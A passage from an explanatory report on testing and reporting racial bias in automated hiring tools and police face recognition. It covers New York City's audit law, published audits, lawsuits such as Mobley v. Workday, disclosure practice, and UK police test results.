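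An audit can also miss bias that a later update introduces. The auditors made no claims about pymetrics products after summer 2020, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that their results hold only for one measure, one set of data and one moment. A hiring tool that relies on another company's language model can start behaving differently without the employer doing anything. Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to require a new assessment after any material change. Between assessments, the employer can rerun a fixed set of private test cases after each update and keep comparing the pass rates of real applicants.

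### People who follow the software

Companies often answer concerns about a biased tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested that defence at the University of Washington in an experiment with 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interviews. Four of the men were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which people weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and only one from the other.

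The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three had simulated ones, which were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias copied rates that the researchers had measured in real models, or reversed them. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
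|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. People resisted only the one-sided recommendations, and did so only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

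The design made it easy to copy the software, because the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it, and they were not professional recruiters with a job to fill. People might resist more if a biased recommendation meant rejecting somebody clearly better. Earlier studies, including *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, in which people could decide whether to use a model's help, have reached different conclusions about whether humans reduce or amplify a model's bias. The hospital study offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. The doctors there knew their patients and had good reason to correct the tool, yet the Black share of those who joined the programme was barely higher than the scores alone would have produced.

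An employer can directly measure how the tool influences recruiters by hiding its recommendation for a random share of applications and comparing whom the recruiters choose with and without it.

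## Laws that require bias audits and what they have produced

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Researchers have since collected more than a hundred of these audits, so they are the best available evidence of what happens when a government orders such tests.

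### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that term to tools in which a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. A tool qualifies only if the employer also uses its score, ranking or label as the only factor in a decision, as the factor with the most weight, or to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The department's slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), give an example of overruling in which software removes people from a list of ten applicants whom human reviewers had picked for interviews.

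If our warehouse company were hiring in New York, its tool would need an audit because the recruiter never opens the applications the tool rejects. It would not need one if the recruiter read every application and gave the score no more weight than any other factor. The employer decides which description fits its hiring process, and outsiders can rarely check.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

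### What an audit has to report

If a tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor must calculate these figures for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two, up to 23 ratios in all. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate.

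The rule includes a worked example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule. But the *z*-test described earlier gives 2.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The law does not require that test, and a reader who looked only at the ratio might see nothing to investigate.

The median is also a poor substitute for the threshold an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and the Black average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. With the median as the cutoff, the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio falls to about 0.66, but the published ratio would still be 0.85.

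Auditors must normally use records of real decisions, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other companies' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. It can use test data instead if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule does not define. The summary must then explain why the auditor did not use records and how the test data was created.

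New York City does not require a hiring tool to pass its bias audit. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58, and the rule does not direct the employer to act on this result. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's outcome. Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but they don't have to offer another way to apply. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a separate city agency handles complaints under them.

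### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses and shops.

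Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, and several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that would cost much more than the city's fines. Those fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a maximum of $547,500 a year.

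Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, whereas 2.3% of ratios were that low in the Cornell study. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

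The quality of the audits varied a lot. Some auditors had no real scores, so they generated random ones, which reveal nothing about the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue published partly identical results, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

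Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assigned these applicants to groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

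### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The department that enforces the law never had much capacity to do so. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

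A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

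The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Although these violations were not proven, the difference is too large to be explained by stricter reviewing alone.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources. That refusal matters more than the promises because the Cornell study had shown that applicants can learn little from outside.

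WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But many of Levine's other early priorities concern prices and subscriptions, and more staff won't settle which tools the audit law covers.

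### What Eightfold's "pass" means

Eightfold sells software that rates how well a candidate matches a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) presents an audit by the firm BABL AI, signed in March 2026, which the software passed. The main results by race cover 2024 and 2025:

| | Impact ratio | Scoring rate | Assessments (millions) |
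|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.938 | 63.0% | 4.9 |
| Black | 0.965 | 64.8% | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 1.000 | 67.2% | 2.1 |
| White | 0.964 | 64.8% | 5.3 |
| Race unknown | Not given | Not given | 85.6 |

The lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex was 0.88, for Asian women. Eightfold deserves some credit for publishing the group sizes and the number of unknowns, which many companies leave out. The company also states that no audit can certify a model as free of bias.

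The word "pass" comes from the auditor, BABL, since the law sets no pass mark. Eightfold emphasises that every ratio is above 0.8 but does not say what BABL required for a pass on disparate impact. The software also passed the governance and risk assessment checks, for which BABL reviewed evidence such as screenshots, meeting minutes and staff testimony. These checks may be useful, but they don't measure how the software treats anyone. Eightfold ran the statistical tests itself, two months before BABL signed the audit.

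The audit's biggest weakness, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that race is unknown for 85% of the roughly 101 million assessments. If the people whose race is unknown have the same racial make-up as the rest, the audit counted about 2.2 million of 14.7 million assessments of Black candidates. Its results describe people who chose to state their race, or whose employers asked, and these people may differ from everyone else.

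The scoring rates are also odd, because no more than half of all scores can be above the median, yet every group's rate is above 60%. One explanation is that people who stated their race scored better than those who did not. Another is that Eightfold counted scores "at or above" the median, whereas the city's rule counts only scores above it. Because scores move in half-star steps, many candidates could be exactly at the median. For example, if the median is three stars, 65% of both Black and white candidates could score at or above it. If 35% of Black candidates and 25% of white candidates score exactly three stars, only 30% of Black candidates and 40% of white candidates are above the median. The impact ratio would then be 1.0 by Eightfold's method and 0.75 by the city's. The results don't include the number of candidates at each star rating, so readers can't check whether this happened.

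The audit also combines many employers and jobs, a practice that hid adverse impact in individual positions in the pymetrics records. A reader can't look up a particular employer or job, or see what happens if an employer interviews only candidates with four stars or more. Publishing the star ratings by race for each large employer, even without names, would provide most of this information.

### Europe, Colorado and California

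The EU's AI Act requires more work than New York's law but less public disclosure. It classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk. The maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For hiring tools, the maker normally carries out the required assessment itself and does not have to publish results by race. Regulators can demand the documentation, a kind of access that New York's department has seldom sought.

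European makers were due to meet these duties from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The amendments also widened the permission to process racial data.

Colorado passed a similar law in 2024. It would have required makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most users to assess the systems' effects every year. Lawmakers delayed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and a chance to have a person review those decisions.

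California does not require a bias audit either, but its employment rules give companies a reason to do one. Since October 2025, courts deciding a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its tool, how recent and thorough the test was, its results, and the employer's response. Failing to test or ignoring a bad result can therefore count against an employer in California, while an employer in New York may be safer without a published result. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California lawmakers are considering further requirements for testing and transparency.

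According to National Law Review, Illinois's Human Rights Act has covered employers' use of AI since January 2026, and Connecticut has passed a broad AI law that also covers hiring tools.

### The dispute over disparate impact

While some states were adding rules, the federal government was withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. Its 2026 opinion on Title VII and the changes to lending rules, both described earlier, continued this withdrawal.

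But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring their own suits against employers. States can also keep the standard in their own laws. New York State has amended its Human Rights Law to include a similar test, under which a practice with a discriminatory effect must serve a business necessity that a less discriminatory practice could not.

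Critics of disparate impact, including the Office of Legal Counsel, argue that it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. In the New Haven case, the city threw out the results of its firefighters' promotion exam. The Supreme Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters in 2009, holding that an employer needs strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact suit before it can discard results to avoid one. Critics add that groups differ in schooling, experience and location for many reasons that an employer did not cause. If any gap can lead to an expensive lawsuit, a cautious employer may adjust its hiring until the gap disappears.

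Supporters reply that the law does not require equal numbers across racial groups, since an employer can defend any practice that the job requires. They also argue that intent is hard to prove and sometimes absent, a point that is especially strong for software. The hospital tool that predicted cost disadvantaged Black patients, apparently without anyone intending it, so a law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would do little about it.

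The critics' worry applies more to some remedies than to others. Adding points to the scores of Black applicants treats individuals differently because of race. Replacing a biased label, or dropping a requirement that does not predict performance, changes the rule for everyone. Choosing between two equally accurate models because one has a smaller racial gap is a harder case, because the developer considers race when choosing the model, but the model does not use race to score applicants. This still seems more defensible than what New Haven did, because the employer is not taking away a result that an applicant has already earned. Disparate-impact law works best when it pushes employers towards changes of this kind. The risk of quotas is greatest when employers treat the four-fifths rule as a target.

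### What a lawsuit can open

Outsiders learn from an audit only what the company agrees to provide or the law requires it to publish. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can get more through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. The evidence can include scores for real applicants, internal bias tests, emails about known problems, and records of which employers turned on which features.

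*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of this approach for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in 2023. He says its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting applicants. This matters beyond Workday because New York's law puts its duties on employers, who often can't see inside the tools they rent. Without the disputed disparate-impact standard, Mobley's race claim would have ended with this ruling.

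In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Workday had said in a filing that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Lin later ordered the company to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features, information that no published audit would have revealed. The nationwide group is defined by age rather than race, so there may be much less evidence on race.

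The dispute was still unresolved in June 2026. That month, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reported the accusation that Workday's software had blocked a man from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Courts have so far decided which claims can proceed but have not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

Even a successful suit may not make the evidence public. Courts often let companies mark records as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents them at trial. Companies can also try to withhold their own tests by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits with outside lawyers. The plaintiff could normally still get the underlying hiring records through discovery and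 have experts repeat the analysis, but those experts would have to determine the applicants' race themselves.

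## Reporting bias once it is found

An evaluator who finds that the warehouse company's tool passes too few Black applicants still has to persuade somebody to act on the finding. The maker will look for mistakes, as it should, so the report needs enough detail for a sceptical reader to check the test. It also has to reach people who can change the tool or stop using it.

### What a sceptical reader needs

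A useful report of a disparity covers at least the following:

- The system: its maker, version and settings, the threshold, the dates of the test and, for a language model, the prompt.
- The data: where the cases came from, which ones the evaluator left out and why.
- The racial labels: who supplied them, and how many are missing among people who passed and people who failed.
- The results: counts as well as rates for each group, with confidence intervals.
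- The tests that found nothing, and how large a gap each could have missed.
- The limits: which jobs, places, thresholds and groups the results don't cover.
- Money and control: who paid, who chose the questions, and who could change the text.

Counts matter because a ratio can seem more exact than it is. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, repeats the finding that the top-performing face recognition system of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Without counts, a reader can't tell whether the men's rate is based on thousands of errors or a handful.

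Evaluators tend to leave out tests that found nothing, because the results seem dull. But a reader can't judge one significant gap without knowing whether the evaluator made two comparisons or 200. The system's maker also needs the null results to help narrow down the cause.

Disclosing who had control over a study means reporting who influenced its methods as well as who paid for it. Bommasani and colleagues state that they discussed their data cleaning with staff at pymetrics, the vendor whose records they studied, and that pymetrics recommended counting a score above 0.5 as a pass. Neither fact discredits the study, but a reader who knows them can ask whether a different cut-off would have changed the result.

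### Model cards and official guidance

The best-known format for such information is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's version, intended uses, training data and test data, and reports the model's performance by group, including intersectional groups.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for software that detects smiles in photographs. The card gave error rates with confidence intervals for younger and older men and women, and showed that the software was especially likely to be wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling. They also warned on the card that the test data had no labels for race or skin type, so a buyer would at least know that nobody had tested for racial gaps.

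In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Makers usually described how they had trained the model but often left the sections on evaluation and limitations empty.

Official guidance mostly covers testing and record-keeping, and is less specific about what to publish. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to evaluate bias and document the results, but sets no format. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring makers of high-risk systems to keep dated and signed test reports and, where appropriate, to describe performance for specific groups of people in their instructions to customers. An employer using a hiring system would therefore receive figures that an applicant might never see. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in *Why data protection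 lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that every British police force using face recognition should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, but did not list what a force should publish afterwards.

### A specimen finding

Suppose the warehouse company has added a voluntary question about race, which the screening tool does not see, and has hired an evaluator. A short finding might read:

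> From January to October 2026, version 4.2 of the screening tool, with a fixed threshold of 62 out of 100, passed 190 of 500 Black applicants for warehouse supervisor (38%) and 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants (50%). The impact ratio is 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.86). These figures cover everyone who applied and reported their race as Black or white, with one application per person. Another 120 applicants did not report their race, and the tool passed 54 of them. Depending on their race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.65 or as high as 0.91. The 90 applicants from other groups were too few to analyse. The evaluator also submitted 40 invented applications, each under ten pairs of names. The tool passed the white-named versions 3.5 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 7.6), so this test did not settle whether names affect the decision. The evaluator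 made no other comparisons. The records do not show which input causes the gap, or how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The results apply only to this job and threshold. The company paid the evaluator a fixed fee in advance. The company and the tool's maker could point out factual errors in a draft but could not change or block the findings. The evaluator recommends that recruiters read the rejected applications until the maker has explained the gap and a retest shows that it has closed.

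The finding does not use the word "discrimination" because neither the cause of the gap nor the company's legal defence is known. It also reports the two tests separately. A careless summary could present the inconclusive name test as showing that "names make no difference" or that "the tool penalises Black names", and the data support neither claim. The range from 0.65 to 0.91 comes from assigning the 120 missing people to the two groups in the most extreme ways. Even the most favourable assignment leaves a gap, which is worth pointing out if the tool's maker blames the missing data.

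### Whom to tell, and when

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 45 or 90 days. Evaluators can do the same, since the maker can spot mistakes in the test and may be the only party able to find the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the hospital tool that predicted cost, which confirmed the problem on a far larger set of patients.

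But a long delay is harder to justify for bias than for security. Keeping a security flaw secret stops attackers from exploiting it. Few people could exploit the news that a hiring tool passes too few Black applicants, while the tool may reject more of them each week the news is withheld. A few weeks seems enough for a maker to check the figures, even if a repair takes longer.

The evaluator should tell the organisation that uses the tool at about the same time as the maker, because the organisation can act before the tool is repaired. The warehouse company, for example, could have recruiters start reading every application tomorrow. Regulators can demand evidence that an outsider cannot get, so the evaluator should tell one early if the harm is serious, if the maker does not reply, or if the evaluator fears that someone will delete records.

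The people affected are usually the last to learn of the bias, if they learn of it at all, and the delay can make them miss the deadline for a legal claim. In the United States, a worker generally has 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. An applicant rejected in January who learns of the disparity in December may be too late to file. An employer that accepts a finding of bias could write to the people it rejected and offer to reconsider them.

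Publishing the findings informs everyone else, including other employers who use the same tool. Evaluators shouldn't make publication depend on the maker's agreement, but they should include the maker's reply. A confidentiality clause may bar a hired evaluator from telling anyone except the client, so evaluators should negotiate disclosure before the work begins.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

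Buolamwini and Gebru followed a procedure like this in *Gender Shades*. They sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ the results for their products in December 2017, about two months before publication. Microsoft answered that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. IBM replied in the most detail and announced a new version. Face++ did not reply.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the three products again in August 2018, on the same parliamentary portraits. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

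| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. IBM tested its new version on portraits it had gathered itself and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%, and without outside testers, only IBM's much lower figure would have been available.

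The table is good evidence that companies could make the repair quickly. It also suggests, but can't prove, that naming them made them do it. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Face analysis was improving everywhere, and some of the updates may have been under way before the letters arrived. The table covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. The named companies also knew what kind of test they would face again, and may have improved more on that kind of picture than on others.

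*Saving Face* (2020) supplies part of the missing comparison, because by then Amazon had been named too. Amazon had disputed the 2019 results, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face. *Saving Face* tested products on celebrity photographs. The gap in accuracy at guessing sex between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.50 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the photographs were different, but Amazon's gap had fallen from 31 points to 0.50, even though the company had publicly rejected the earlier finding.

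The same audit found large disparities at Amazon and Microsoft on other tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may push companies to fix only the task the auditors tested. Evaluators who want broader fixes should vary the tasks between audits and keep some secret.

Sometimes a company responds by dropping the feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, which stopped using software to crop most image previews. Users had complained that the software cut Black people out of pictures, and the company's own test found a small preference for white faces.

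### What British police did with their results

The most important British case received no publicity in its first year. In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software that police use to search custody photographs. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested the wrong people more often when the search picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

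The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering forces to raise the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

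The police also argued that the software never decides anything. The Home Office says that a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police must find other evidence before they act. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time and harm the people wrongly identified. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match.

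Because the percentages count searches that returned any candidate, correct or not, the drop from 56% to 14% does not show who was right. If most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, the higher threshold saved officers work. If many were real suspects who scored low because the camera footage was poor, it let offenders go unidentified. The police needed to report how many searches at each threshold led to a confirmed identification and how many led officers to the wrong person. With those figures, the council could have considered a compromise, such as allowing the lower threshold only for serious crimes and missing people.

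### Publication in December 2025

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the chiefs had learned of the problem. According to its summary, the software, at the setting police used, was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", and it returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database.

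Readers should not have to infer the threshold police were using, but the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was. It can be estimated from the 99% figure. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that level at a threshold of about 0.80 and found only about 97% of people at 0.85, so police were probably using 0.80 or lower, where false positives were already far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people.

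The next day, the ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, called for timely publication of such research. These complaints seem justified, because with earlier notice the regulator could have examined the decision to lower the threshold when the police made it, instead of 14 months later.

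The Home Office said it planned to try out its replacement algorithm, from Idemia, early in 2026. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the existing safeguards worked.

According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, that forces did not always record their searches, and that they kept custody photographs they should have deleted. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The first two findings weaken the police's main defence, because an officer's review protects people only if the officer carries it out, and without records nobody can tell whether that happened.

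CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 for the national database, so both probably describe the same system. If so, the share of searches returning a possible match was higher than the 56% recorded before the brief change of 2024, and there is no sign that police had gone back to the stricter threshold.

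Other official findings that year were similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that police followed data protection rules less well when searching stored pictures than when using live cameras. The regulator told forces to keep clear records and to check their systems for accuracy and bias. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog. A duty to tell that watchdog about adverse test results within a few weeks would directly address what went wrong in 2024.

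### Why Essex Police paused its cameras

Essex Police uses live face recognition, in which cameras on vans compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. The force commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, whose researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system identified about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others.

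This gap is unusual because the system worked better for Black people than for white people. The force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) puts the difference at about 10 in every 100. Correctly recognising a wanted man does him no wrong, but if a white man wanted for the same offence more often goes unnoticed, the law falls more heavily on Black offenders.

False alerts were rare, but four of the six involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 24%. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes these figures from the Cambridge report. If false alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, four or more of the six would involve Black people only about 3% of the time. However, the actors walked past repeatedly, so one person could account for more than one alert. The researchers sensibly called the finding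 suggestive rather than conclusive.

Jennings summarises the same result as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification." Six false alerts are far too few to support that claim, and the imbalance among them suggested the opposite. A summary by the organisation being tested is a poor substitute for the original report.

The force paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One came from a tiny, low-quality watchlist picture that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. The third involved a side-on picture of a missing child and scored 75.46, so a moderately higher threshold would not have prevented it. Jennings also cites the Cambridge results as a reason for the pause.

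The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software, using footage from earlier deployments in London and Wales. It also found that the system identified Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55. The two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions, since both found a gap in the same direction.

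The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO mentioned it in its article on police use. By then the force felt ready to restart. Its supplier, Corsight, had tightened the limits on picture quality and changed the algorithm to reduce the gap. The police's chief scientific adviser had advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and saw little benefit in a lower one. Jennings records that the force will now review alerts and their outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter.

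The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and using a system it had not tested. The charge is partly fair, because although the force had run a two-day trial with its own officers in July 2024, its main evidence on bias was a set of American results from 2022 that the supplier provided. The NIST figures among them covered false matches, whereas the clearest gap in Cambridge was in correct identifications. They were also for a different algorithm, Corsight_003, from the one the laboratory later tested, Apollo 4.

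The force's running totals show why a report has to define what it counts. Essex recorded four false alerts from 2.6 million faces seen. The laboratory found about one false alert per 5,700 people when it used a watchlist of 18,000 names. Essex's lists average about 2,000 names, so if false alerts fall in proportion, the force would have had about 50. Perhaps conditions in Essex were easier, the cameras counted the same faces repeatedly, or the force left out alerts that an operator dismissed at once.

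### Legal protection for outside testers

Both police forces and the Home Office commissioned their own tests. Outside testers often take a legal risk, because a matched-pair test needs invented applicants and most websites forbid false profiles. In 2016 American academics sued the government because they feared that such research on hiring sites could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A federal court held in 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that breaking a site's terms of service is not by itself a crime under that law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing for racial bias may not count.

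A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the tester's account. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. The threat alone can deter a doctoral student or a small charity.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to two kinds of *safe harbour*. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical one adds a promise not to suspend their accounts, and an independent body decides who qualifies so that companies can't favour friendly researchers. Companies worry that people with bad intentions will call themselves researchers. That is a real concern when someone tests whether a model will reveal dangerous information, but a minor one when someone submits the same résumé under two names.

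A company's voluntary safe harbour protects only people who test that company's systems, and the company can withdraw it. A law would be more dependable, but lawmakers have been slow to pass one. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption for research on bias in generative AI, partly because it thought the main obstacles lay outside the copyright rule in question. In 2021 Twitter went further than a safe harbour by publishing its image-cropping code and paying prizes to outsiders who found biases in it.

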